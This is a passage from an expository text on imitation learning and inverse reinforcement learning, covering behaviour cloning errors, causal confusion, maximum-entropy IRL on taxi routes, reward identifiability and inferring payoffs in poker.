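To estimate how bad this can get, suppose a flight has *T* steps. As long as the copy is in situations like the recorded ones, it makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake and loses one point on that step and every later one. A first mistake at step *t* has a probability of at most *e* and costs *T* − *t* + 1 points. Adding this up over all the steps gives an average loss of at most

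*e*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *eT*(*T* + 1)/2

which grows with *T*². If *e* is one in 10,000, a flight of 1,000 steps loses up to about 50 points and a flight of 2,000 steps up to about 200. If the copy could recover immediately from each mistake, it would lose only *eT*, or 0.1 and 0.2 points.

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that this quadratic growth can happen even in a problem with only three states, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) recount in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The following year, Ross and colleagues published a method called DAgger, in which the demonstrator corrects the copy. The copy flies, and the pilot says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The program adds these answers to its data, learns again and repeats the process, so its data come to include the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

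The benefit depends on how easily the pilot could recover from a mistake. If one wrong action followed by normal flying loses at most *μ* points, the total loss is roughly *μeT*. When *μ* is 5, the 1,000-step flight loses about half a point instead of 50. If a single mistake can crash the plane, *μ* may be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning can often avoid the quadratic cost too. The program has to score each candidate policy by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded actions, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. For a pilot who always does the same thing in the same situation, the argument goes roughly like this:

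1. Until a copy first disagrees with the pilot, its flight is one that the pilot could have flown. Recorded flights are therefore a fair test of whether it will get through a flight without disagreeing.
2. If a candidate would disagree at some point in more than a fraction *d* of flights, its chance of matching all of *n* recorded flights is less than (1 − *d*)^*n*.
3. With 1,000 candidates and 300 recorded flights, there is less than a 5% chance that any candidate with *d* above 3.3% matches them all.
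4. A flight with a disagreement loses at most *T* points, so the average loss is at most about 0.033*T*. It grows with *T* and not with *T*².

This requires the pilot's real policy to be among the candidates and each candidate to use the same rule throughout the flight. If the program has to learn a separate rule for every step, the number of candidates multiplies with each step and the quadratic growth comes back. It can also come back if the demonstrator acts partly at random, as Dan does when he bluffs, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

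Foster and colleagues varied the length of the task in experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, and measured the copy's shortfall as a share of the total reward. This share did not grow as the task got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

### Why a control stick is harder to copy than a chess move

A copy of a chess player can choose exactly the same move as the player, but a copy of a pilot will put the stick in a slightly wrong position at almost every step, because there are infinitely many positions to choose from. So an argument that counts flights without any disagreement between the copy and the pilot no longer works.

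The outcome then depends on whether the small errors fade or grow. If each step shrinks the existing error by 10% and adds a new error of 0.001 degrees, the total never exceeds 0.01 degrees. If each step instead increases the error by 10%, a single error of 0.001 degrees grows to almost 14 degrees after 100 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that copying can cause this kind of growth even in a system where disturbances naturally die away. They imagine two possible aircraft, each with an expert pilot whose way of flying keeps that aircraft steady but would make the other unstable. The recorded flights are not enough to tell which aircraft the copy will fly. Either aircraft would settle down by itself if the copy did nothing, but doing nothing is not imitation, and if the copy imitates closely, its errors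 may grow exponentially in one of the two.

The result covers any copy whose actions change smoothly with the situation and involve no more than simple random noise, however the program arrived at that policy. Inferring a reward function from the same flights and acting on it therefore does not avoid the problem, unless the program can also try things out in the aircraft.

More complicated policies can do better than plain cloning. With *action chunking*, the copy takes several actions in a row before it observes the situation again. A *diffusion policy* draws each action from a flexible probability distribution. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, plain cloning accumulated large errors, the diffusion policy did better, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. However, doing nothing produced larger errors at first but did not accumulate them, so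 it eventually beat all the learned policies.

The theorem describes a worst case, and the walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous controls too. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works well if the demonstrations are varied enough and the expert's way of acting keeps the system steady. This fits Bain and Sammut's earlier observation that training with noise made copies somewhat more robust, since noise pushes the pilot into a wider range of situations. Such variety is hard to get in complicated tasks. Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024), in *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, note that a finite set of demonstrations can hardly cover all the situations a robot might encounter.

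A program that knew how the aircraft responds to its controls could, in principle, avoid the exponential growth, because the proof assumes that the program doesn't know this. This may partly explain why copies with a separate model of the aircraft did so well. Šuc and colleagues found that the model could be quite rough. They used three linear equations fitted to three flights.

### Braking because the brake light is on

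Besides compounding small mistakes, a copy can go wrong by learning to respond to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this *causal confusion*. Its main example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light and the braking nearly always occur together in the record, so a program may learn to brake when the light is on.

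Such a program could match a recorded drive well, as an invented example shows. Suppose the recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver stops for pedestrians ten times, braking for 20 moments each time. The light comes on and goes off one moment late, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first moment of each stop and the first moment after it. It matches 98% of the record. If the program's camera misses one pedestrian in five, the rule "brake if you see a pedestrian" is wrong at 40 of the 200 braking moments and matches 96%. Counting matches would favour the wrong rule, as it did with Dan's two copies. But when a copy that follows the light rule drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the copy never brakes and the light never comes on.

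More drives of the same kind would not change these percentages. A better camera would help, because the pedestrian rule would then match every moment. It would also help if the driver corrected the copy. The copy would keep approaching pedestrians with the light off, and the driver would keep telling it to brake, adding to the only ten such moments in the original record.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in Atari games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Copies that could see it played worse than copies that could not. To fix this, the researchers trained a policy that could work with any subset of the available features, then found out which subset to use by letting the copy play or by asking an expert what to do in a few chosen situations.

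The same mistake was possible in the flight experiments, because the tree for each control could use the settings of the other controls. If a pilot always cut the thrust just before lowering the flaps, a tree could predict the flaps from the thrust without using any information about the landing.

The newer guarantees for cloning do not remove this risk. They assume that the pilot's or driver's real policy is among the candidates, which may not be true when the camera is unreliable. Foster and colleagues cite de Haan and colleagues' work as an example of the instabilities in cloning that probably occur in practice, and say that current theory's assumptions are often too coarse to explain them.

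### What more flights can't show

More data of the right kind can fix both problems. A copy can learn how to recover from errors by training on flights that stray off course, and it can learn whether to respond to the light or the pedestrian from drives in which only one of them appears. In both cases the copy is getting an action wrong, and the demonstrator can supply the correct one.

Not knowing the goal is a different problem, because the copy may not be making any mistakes yet. In *Learning to Fly*, the pilots began the left turn when they reached the last grid line drawn on the ground, about 42,000 feet north of the runway. For the copies, the researchers' own code determined when to turn. A program that had to learn this from flight records might turn too early or too late if it had only a few flights to learn from, but with thousands it could turn at exactly the right point.

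It still could not determine why the pilot turned there. The pilot might be following the grid line, keeping to a fixed distance, or leaving enough room to line up with the runway. All three explanations predict the same turn on every flight over that landscape. Having the pilot correct the copy might not help, because a copy that has drifted off course still flies over the same grid and heads back to the same runway.

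Moving the last grid line 5,000 feet further north, but not the runway, would make a pilot who was following the line turn later. A pilot who still turned in the usual place might be keeping to a fixed distance or leaving room for the landing. Telling those two apart would require moving the runway as well.

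## Taxi routes: recovering what drivers value

The pilots in *Learning to Fly* always returned to the same runway, so nobody could tell from their flights why they turned where they did. Taxi drivers go somewhere different on almost every trip, while their dislike of delays and awkward turns probably stays much the same. If a driver uses a bridge to reach some places and avoids it on the way to others, those trips show more about how much the driver values the bridge than any number of trips to one place would.

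In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from their routes. Their method built on two earlier attempts to infer rewards from behaviour, both of which left too many possible answers.

### Why a reward of zero fits everything

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. In every state, the action the agent took must be worth at least as much as any alternative. If the reward depends only on the state, and *R* lists the reward for each state, then for every action *a*

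(*P*_*π* − *P*_*a*)(*I* − *βP*_*π*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *P*_*π* and *P*_*a* are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy and under action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The term (*I* − *βP*_*π*)⁻¹*R* adds up the discounted rewards that follow from each state, and the first bracket compares where the policy and action *a* lead.

A reward of zero in every state always satisfies this condition, because both sides are then zero. A driver with this reward has no reason to prefer one route to another, so every route is optimal.

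Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes the rule as maximising the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. The penalty favours reward functions that are nonzero in only a few states. If it is too heavy, the rule again returns a reward of zero everywhere, which happened in Amin and Singh's own tests.

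The rule is a guess about what people's goals are usually like. A driver who finds two routes almost equally good has a reward function with a small margin, but the rule would select one with a large margin. Inconsistent drivers are a bigger problem. If someone takes two different routes between the same two places, the condition implies that both are equally good, and after enough such trips, a reward of zero may be the only one that still fits.

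### Matching a driver's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for something easier than the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in a particular lane or hitting another car. They then calculated how much of each feature a policy produces on average, with later moments counting for less:

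*μ*(*π*) = E_*π*[ Σ *β*^*t* *φ*(*s*_*t*) ]

where *φ*(*s*) lists the features of state *s*. If *w* lists the weights, the value of a policy is *w* · *μ*(*π*), which means each total multiplied by its weight and then added up. Two policies with the same totals must have the same value, whatever the weights are. A program that matches the expert's totals therefore does as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if nobody finds out what those standards are.

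The program finds such a policy as follows.

1. It starts with any policy and calculates its totals.
2. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If even that margin is tiny, it stops.
4. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and goes back to step 2.

Some mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert's totals almost exactly. In a test on a 128-by-128 grid, this method needed far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the expert's action in squares covered by the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere.

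Abbeel and Ng also demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each, and the program reproduced all of them recognisably. In one style, the driver stayed off the road to the right and came back onto it to hit cars. In another, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. Both demonstrations had the same collision total, 0.06, so that total could not distinguish crashing on purpose from not caring about crashes. The program did distinguish them, giving collisions a weight of about 0.11 for the first driver and 0.01 for the second.

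Other weights in the same results lacked this support. For the driver who stayed in the middle lane, the program gave the left lane a weight of −0.28 and the right lane −0.51. The driver never used either, so the demonstration doesn't show that the right lane was worse than the left. Abbeel and Ng state that their method does not necessarily recover the true reward and that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

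### The Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the positions to a road map and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or circular. They trained their model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

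In their version of the Markov decision process, each state is a road segment and each action is a move from one segment to the next. The map had more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 moves. The researchers assumed that drivers try to reach a destination while trading off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors. The destination changed from trip to trip, but drivers' preferences among roads and turns stayed the same, so the model could learn them from all the trips together.

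They described each route by 22 numbers. Some were the miles driven on each category of road, classified by type, speed and number of lanes. The rest were counts of each kind of move: straight on, left, right, hard left and hard right.

Many sets of route probabilities would give the same average totals as the drivers' routes. Some of them would favour one route over another for no reason that the totals support. The researchers chose the set with the highest *entropy*, the same measure of uncertainty that ID3 uses to pick its questions. This keeps the probabilities as even as the totals allow, and it leads to a simple formula. For a route *ζ* with feature totals *f*_*ζ*,

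*P*(*ζ*) = exp(*θ* · *f*_*ζ*) / *Z*

where *θ* lists the weights and *Z* is the sum of exp(*θ* · *f*) over all the possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely. This is noisy rationality applied to whole routes, so a driver's occasional detour no longer rules out every reward except zero.

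### Finding the weights

Training means finding the weights that make the recorded routes as probable as possible. If *L* is the average logarithm of their probability, then its gradient, which shows how *L* changes with each weight, is

∇*L* = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

If the drivers average three miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts two, the weight on motorway miles should go up. When the two averages match for every feature, no small change in the weights can improve the fit. On a road map where each move has only one possible result, *L* has no local maximum lower than its global maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

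Calculating the expected totals is the hard part because a city has far too many routes to list. A small invented map shows how the algorithm avoids listing them. A driver wants to get from A to B. One road goes directly there and has a cost of 2. Another goes to a junction J and has a cost of 1. Two roads lead from J to B, each with a cost of 1, so all three routes have a total cost of 2.

1. The program gives the destination B a score of 1.
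2. It works backwards. The score of a road is exp(−cost) times the score of the place it leads to, and the score of a place is the sum for the roads leaving it. Each road from J scores 0.37, so J scores 0.74. At A, the road to J scores 0.27 and the direct road 0.135, so A scores 0.41.
3. It divides each road's score by the score of the place it leaves. The driver therefore goes to J with probability 0.27/0.41, or two thirds, and directly to B with probability one third.
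4. It places the driver at A with probability 1.
5. It works forwards, using the probabilities from step 3. The driver reaches J two thirds of the time and then takes each of the two roads one third of the time.
6. It adds up how often the driver uses each road and multiplies by the road's features to get the expected totals.

The program then compares these totals with the observed ones, adjusts the weights and repeats all six steps. Suppose the direct road is the only motorway on the map and real drivers take it on 60% of trips. The model predicts 33%, so the program lowers the cost of motorway driving. The totals agree once the direct road's cost falls from 2 to about 0.9.

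For the real map, the researchers saved time by considering only a smaller set of reasonably good routes.

The small map also shows how this model differs from an earlier one, which applies noisy rationality at each turning. Two roads leave A, and both lead to B at a total cost of 2, so the earlier model would give each road half the probability. The direct route would get 50% and the other two routes 25% each, although a driver has no reason to prefer any of them. Ziebart and colleagues point out that in such a model the best route may not even be the most likely one.

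### How well the model predicted

The researchers gave each model the start and end of the trips they had held back. The table compares each model's predicted route with the one the driver took.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each turning, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
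| Noisy choice at each turning, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

*Maximum margin planning* looks for weights that make the recorded routes score better than all others by a clear margin. The method works badly when no such weights exist.

The maximum-entropy model was significantly better than the others on both measures. But predicting that drivers take the fastest route matched 72% of the distance, and the best model matched only about six percentage points more by learning drivers' preferences. Matching routes is therefore a weak test of whether a model has those preferences right.

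The difference was larger when the researchers scored the probabilities that the models gave to drivers' actual routes. The average log probability was −6.85 for the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 for the model of choices at each turning, so the maximum-entropy model typically gave the actual route nearly three times the probability.

The learned weights are easier to understand in units of time. The researchers set the weight for interstate driving to match a speed of 65 miles per hour, then expressed the weights for turns and other roads in seconds. They also found that each road segment added a penalty of 1.4 seconds, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

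The model can also infer a driver's destination from part of a route. By Bayes' rule, a possible destination becomes more likely if the driver has moved closer to it, as measured by the model's penalty for the remaining route, and less likely if the driver has moved away. Suppose a driver has come two units closer to a hotel in the west and gone two units further from a stadium in the east. If only the routes with the lowest penalty matter, the odds in favour of the hotel rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The researchers tested this with five destinations around the city.

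If a reason consists of a goal and a belief, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), goes too far in saying that its approach models the "underlying reasons that people take different actions". The 22 features did not include the time of day or the weather, though the researchers mention drivers who avoid a road only at rush hour, or a steep road only in winter. The model could represent such a habit only as a general dislike of roads like that one. This would confuse what the driver wants with what the driver believes about traffic, as a program would if it concluded that Cleo likes calling suspicious bets.

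The model also learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers. If half the drivers hated left turns and the rest did not mind them, the weights would reflect a moderate dislike that no driver had.

### Two tolls

An invented example shows how a change in circumstances can reveal what drivers value. A motorway saves eight minutes. When the toll is £4, 80% of drivers take it, and when the toll is £8, half of them do. Let *v* be the value of a minute in pounds, and let *b* measure how consistently drivers choose the better option. Under noisy rationality, the logarithm of the odds of taking the motorway equals *b* times what the driver gains by taking it. The odds are 4 to 1 at the lower toll and even at the higher one, so

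*b*(8*v* − 4) = ln 4

*b*(8*v* − 8) = 0

Drivers who split evenly must value eight minutes at £8, so the second equation gives *v* = £1. The first equation then gives *b* = (ln 4)/4, or about 0.35.

With only the £4 toll, an observer would have one equation and two unknowns. All the combinations in the table fit it perfectly.

| Value of a minute | Consistency *b* | Share paying a £4 toll | Predicted share paying £8 |
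|---|---|---|---|
| £0.75 | 0.69 | 80% | 20% |
| £1.00 | 0.35 | 80% | 50% |
| £2.00 | 0.12 | 80% | 72% |

Data from more drivers at £4 would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not help anyone choose between these rows. A clone trained only on choices at £4 has no basis for predicting what drivers will do at £8. It might repeat 80% because the toll never changed in its training data.

A clone trained at both tolls could make a sensible prediction for a £6 toll by interpolating between them. The reward model is more useful when something other than the toll changes. If roadworks elsewhere meant that the motorway saved 12 minutes instead of eight, the model would predict that 80% of drivers would pay £8. The clone was trained only on journeys where the motorway saved eight minutes, so it has no basis for this prediction.

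The model's two unknowns can be chosen to fit almost any two percentages, so the first two tolls don't test it. A third toll of £6 would test it, because the model predicts that two thirds of drivers will pay. A very different result would mean that something in the model is wrong. For instance, some drivers' employers may pay their tolls.

Even a correct prediction would leave more than one explanation. All drivers may value time equally but choose inconsistently, or each driver may be perfectly consistent, with some valuing their time more than others. With the right spread of values, the second explanation gives the same percentages at every toll as the first. To tell them apart, we would have to watch the same drivers repeatedly.

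### Different rewards, same choices

Some ambiguity about the rewards is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, which Amin and Singh compare to counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step also leaves it unchanged if the agent carries on forever. But a taxi trip ends, so subtracting the same amount for every road segment encourages the driver to use fewer segments.

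Another kind of change is harder to notice. *Potential shaping* gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*) and adds

*β*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Suppose that a driver is going from a station to an airport, and ignore discounting. Let Φ be 3 at the station, 5 at the airport, 10 at a market and 1 on a river road. Going by the market adds 7 on the way in and subtracts 5 on the way out, a total of 2. Going by the river road subtracts 2 and then adds 4, which also makes 2. Every route from the station to the airport gains exactly 2, so the driver's choice stays the same. A program could therefore conclude that the driver loves arriving at the market and hates leaving it, without ever making a wrong prediction.

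*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that potential shaping and rescaling never change which policies are optimal, and that any other change may do so in some environment. A single environment leaves even more room. If an agent is noisily rational and we know its policy exactly, then for any values *v*(*s*) we care to assign to the states, the reward function

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log *π*(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *β* Σ_*s′* *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)*v*(*s′*)

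leads to that policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this and explain it by counting. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find. The policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. That leaves *n* numbers free. The difficulty is that an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of whatever comes next, and the policy does not show how much each contributes.

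Chance adds another ambiguity when the reward depends on the outcome. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another doesn't change behaviour as long as the average stays the same. If a road is clear half the time and jammed the other half, a driver who gives a clear run 10 and a jam −10 will treat it exactly like one who gives them 2 and −2, since both average zero. If jams happen 80% of the time, the averages fall to −6 and −1.2, and the first driver has much more reason to take another route.

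Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, such ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question being asked. If the toll will always be £4, every row of the toll table gives the same answer. But a government planning to double the toll needs to know which row is right. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly observe that the effect of a new tax on financial trades depends on investors' preferences for trading, which their past trading policy alone does not reveal.

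### Watching in more than one setting

Amin and Singh use an agent on a grid to show why it helps to observe behavior in a second setting. From every starting point, the agent takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It might value only *x*, or it might also get a smaller reward from a square *y* that lies on some of those paths. When the walls are rearranged, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is four steps away and *x* is 11, which shows that it values *y* too. If each further step reduces a reward's value by 20%, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) of what *x* is worth.

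Amin and Singh also show that an experimenter who could rearrange the world at will could find the reward of every state, apart from its units and zero point. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For each other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the current state's reward is 30% of the way from the worst to the best. Halving the range of possible chances seven times finds this percentage to within 1%, and the experimenter can test all the states at once.

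In a more realistic test, the experimenter could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With one maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. The largest error averaged about 0.27 after 25 mazes that the program chose to be informative, compared with about 0.97 after 25 mazes chosen at random.

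For noisily rational agents, Cao and colleagues prove that two settings can be enough. Suppose that two agents have the same reward but live in environments 1 and 2, or discount the future at different rates. The formula above must give the same reward for both, so for every state and action

log *π*₁ + *v*₁ − *β*₁ Σ *p*₁*v*₁ = log *π*₂ + *v*₂ − *β*₂ Σ *p*₂*v*₂

The policies are known, and the unknowns are the values *v*₁ and *v*₂ of each state for the two agents. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward except for one constant added throughout. Rolland and colleagues gave a condition for this that a computer can check: the equations must determine all but one of the unknowns. All 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions met this condition. In a grid of 100 squares, making the agents' moves more random in one environment than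 in the other was enough to meet it.

This can fail if the world contains something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then impossible to identify, however many agents we observe. For example, a driver who enjoys sunny days takes the same roads as one who doesn't care about the weather, because no route changes the weather. Amin and Singh's procedure avoids this problem because an experimenter with complete control of the world could let the driver choose the weather.

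An inferred reward may be good enough for prediction even when the observations don't identify the true reward. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent an extra step. Observing four agents, each under a different wind pattern, did not reveal the true reward, but the reward the program found still gave the best policy for wind patterns it had never seen. Observing more agents provided no further information.

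Assuming that the reward is built from known features can remove the remaining ambiguity. In a standard model of a company's investment decisions, two companies' policies did not identify the reward, because changes in productivity are beyond a company's control. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could identify it exactly. The 22 features probably helped the taxi study in a similar way, because most potential shaping of a city map would require a separate number for each place, not just 22 weights. However, any preference outside the list, such as avoiding a road at rush hour, is attributed to the wrong feature or treated as noise.

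In Villin and colleagues' 2026 experiments, IRL beat cloning most clearly when the learner tried to choose informative settings, but the experts were simulated. Evidence about real people is weaker. The taxi study tested its model only on other trips over the same roads, without the interventions that Tran and colleagues ask for.

### A goal or a summary of behaviour

One could object that a recovered reward is only a compact description of what people do. The 22 taxi weights summarise thousands of trips, but they might not correspond to anything the drivers want. The mathematics partly supports this objection. When its feature totals match the drivers', Ziebart and colleagues' model performs as well as the drivers whatever their real weights are, so good performance is no evidence that the model has found those weights.

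The usual reply is that a mere summary should stop working when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policy, so a model of their old rules will mislead. A reward function can predict the new rules because it represents what people are trying to achieve under either policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that another agent can use a learned reward even if its situation is slightly different, such as when it can reach additional states.

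The toll example gives this reply some support. If drivers' choices at £4 and £8 correctly predict what they do when the motorway saves 12 minutes, then the value of a minute explains more than the two percentages used to calculate it. But correct predictions don't prove that the inferred reward is right. In the wind grid, a wrong reward predicted the agents' behaviour perfectly under new winds, because the wrong and true rewards led to the same behaviour in those settings.

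People may also disagree about what the remaining differences mean. Amin and Singh argue that two reward functions that lead to the same choices in every possible environment are only different descriptions of the same incentives. This is convincing when the rewards are money, but less so if "every possible environment" includes only those a researcher can arrange. The driver who enjoys sunshine and the one who is indifferent to it make the same choices on every road, but sunny weather makes only the first one happier.

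These results also depend on knowing how the agent turns rewards into actions, and on the environment not responding strategically to those actions. Even so, a closed bridge in Pittsburgh would have tested the learned preferences, just as a blocked road tests whether a driver wants to reach the hospital.

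## Payoffs inferred from play between opponents

A poker player has to consider how an opponent will respond to a bet, whereas a taxi driver can plan a route without worrying that a bridge will close because taxi drivers have started using it. Suppose Dan has a weak hand and is thinking of betting 100 chips to win a pot of 100. The bluff gains 60 chips on average against an opponent who calls one bet in five, but loses 60 against one who calls four in five. Dan could have the same goal in both games and still bluff every time in the first and never in the second.

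A method built for a single decision-maker can treat the opponent as part of the environment, acting with fixed probabilities, but this fails when the opponent adapts. If Dan bluffs more, the opponent will start calling more, and a model with a fixed calling rate will predict profits that soon disappear. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) also points out that such methods infer only one reward function and ignore competition and cooperation.

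*Opponent modelling* estimates how someone plays, which is enough to win money from them. *Inverse game theory* instead estimates what the players want, usually by assuming that they are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own policy.

### Estimating how an opponent plays

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) describes a program that models its opponent in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. The program starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each policy the opponent might have, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every hand.

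The difficulty is that a hand that ends in a fold never reveals the opponent's cards. Waterman's implicit version learned nothing from such hands. Southey and colleagues instead add up the probability of the opponent's actions over all the cards the opponent could have held:

*P*(hand | *β*) ∝ Σ_*D* Π_*i* *β*(*b*_*i* | *z*_*i*, *D*)

Here *β* is a candidate policy, *D* is a possible set of private cards, *b*_*i* is the opponent's *i*th action and *z*_*i* is the public information at that point. If the players show their cards, *D* is known and no sum over *D* is needed.

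For example, suppose Dan gets a strong hand 40% of the time and always bets it. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that he never bets weak hands or that he bets a third of them. Dan would bet 40% of the time under the first theory and 60% under the second. Each bet multiplies the odds that he bluffs by 1.5, and each check multiplies them by two thirds. After six bets and four checks, the odds are 2.25 to 1 that Dan bluffs, even if his opponents folded to every bet and the observer never saw his cards.

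The researchers first tried this on Leduc hold'em, a small game they invented with a deck of six cards. Their prior treated each situation separately, with folding, calling and raising all equally likely at its peak. That would not work in Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁸ states, because a player would almost never see the same situation twice. For that game, an expert described a whole policy with ten numbers. Five covered how the opponent plays:

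- how strong a hand the opponent needs to open the betting;
- how strong a hand the opponent needs to raise;
- how often the opponent bluffs, as a fraction of the game-theoretic optimum;
- how often the opponent folds, as a fraction of the optimum;
- how often the opponent plays a strong hand slowly to set a trap.

The other five covered how the opponent thinks the program plays. The prior used game theory as a reference point for bluffs and folds, but did not assume that the opponent was playing an equilibrium.

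In each match of 200 hands, the Bayesian program drew 1,000 policies from the prior, weighted them by how well they fitted the hands so far, and played a best response. In Leduc hold'em it won more than Vexbot, a leading program that relied on observed frequencies. In Texas hold'em the two were about level, with a small advantage for the Bayesian program late in the match. The tests favoured the Bayesian program because the opponents came from the same prior it started with.

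The Bayesian program did slightly better than Vexbot against an opponent playing an equilibrium policy. Vexbot's model could wrongly predict that the opponent would always show a winning hand. Vexbot would then keep folding and never see the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

Southey and colleagues assumed that the opponent's policy never changes, which they call unrealistic. They also did not try to infer the opponent's goals.

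### Whose payoffs a bluffing rate reveals

To infer players' goals, we have to ask which payoffs would make their behaviour sensible. Dan's game fits in a two-by-two table if he either bets only his strong hands or bets every hand, and his opponent either calls or folds when Dan bets. The table shows the average number of chips Dan wins per hand, and the opponent gets the rest of the 100-chip pot.

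| | Opponent calls | Opponent folds |
|---|---|---|
| Dan bets only strong hands | 80 | 40 |
| Dan bets every hand | 20 | 100 |

If Dan bets only strong hands, the opponent should fold. But if the opponent always folds, Dan should bet every hand, and then the opponent should call. The only equilibrium is *mixed*, meaning the players vary their choices at random. Dan bets a third of his weak hands, as given by the earlier bluffing formula, and wins 60 chips on average whether the opponent calls or folds. The opponent calls half the time, so Dan gains nothing by bluffing more or less.

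Now suppose that Dan enjoys bluffing, and that each bluff is worth an extra 20 chips to him. Since 60% of his hands are weak, both numbers in the bottom row rise by 12. Dan's equilibrium bluffing rate stays the same because it depends on what makes the opponent indifferent, and the opponent's payoffs have not changed. But the opponent now has to call 60% of the time to keep Dan indifferent. An observer who recorded only Dan's bets could not tell that he enjoys bluffing.

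If the opponent has an unusual preference, Dan's play changes. Suppose the opponent gets satisfaction worth 50 chips from catching a bluff. Dan then bets only 16 of his 60 weak hands instead of 20, while the opponent still calls half the time. Dan's bluffing rate is therefore evidence about the opponent's payoffs, but not about Dan's own.

We can infer only a little about Dan even from the calling rate. A rate of 60% could mean that he gets 20 chips' worth of pleasure from every bluff, that he gets 50 chips' worth from each successful bluff, or that losing 100 chips on a bluff feels to him like losing only 67.

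*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) gives the general conditions a payoff table must meet to fit the observed play. Given how often the other player chooses each action, all the actions a player uses must have the same expected payoff, and no unused action may have a higher one. The player's own frequencies matter only because they show which actions the player uses. A table of zeros always meets these conditions, just as a reward of zero fitted every taxi route.

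Because of this ambiguity, Barbara and colleagues try to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit. They prove that even this can be impossible if the players are in exact equilibrium. If a player never calls with a certain hand, calling may be much worse than folding, but if the player calls even once in a thousand times, calling and folding must be equally good. An observer would need about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing such a call, and there is no limit to how rare these calls could be.

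The problem becomes solvable if every action a player uses has some minimum probability, or if the observer assumes only that no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy. In the second case, the observer may need more data as that amount gets smaller.

### Predicting play without settling the payoffs

Waugh and colleagues' inverse equilibrium method makes predictions without first choosing one set of payoffs. It uses *regret*, the amount a player would have gained by acting differently while everyone else acted the same. For a driver choosing a route on shared roads, regret is how much better off the driver would have been on another route if all the other drivers had kept to theirs.

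1. Describe each outcome by features such as each driver's travel time and fuel use.
2. For every possible switch, such as from the motorway to a side road, calculate how much the features would have changed on average in the recorded journeys.
3. Consider only predictions in which the greatest average regret is no larger than in the record, whatever weights the drivers give to the features.
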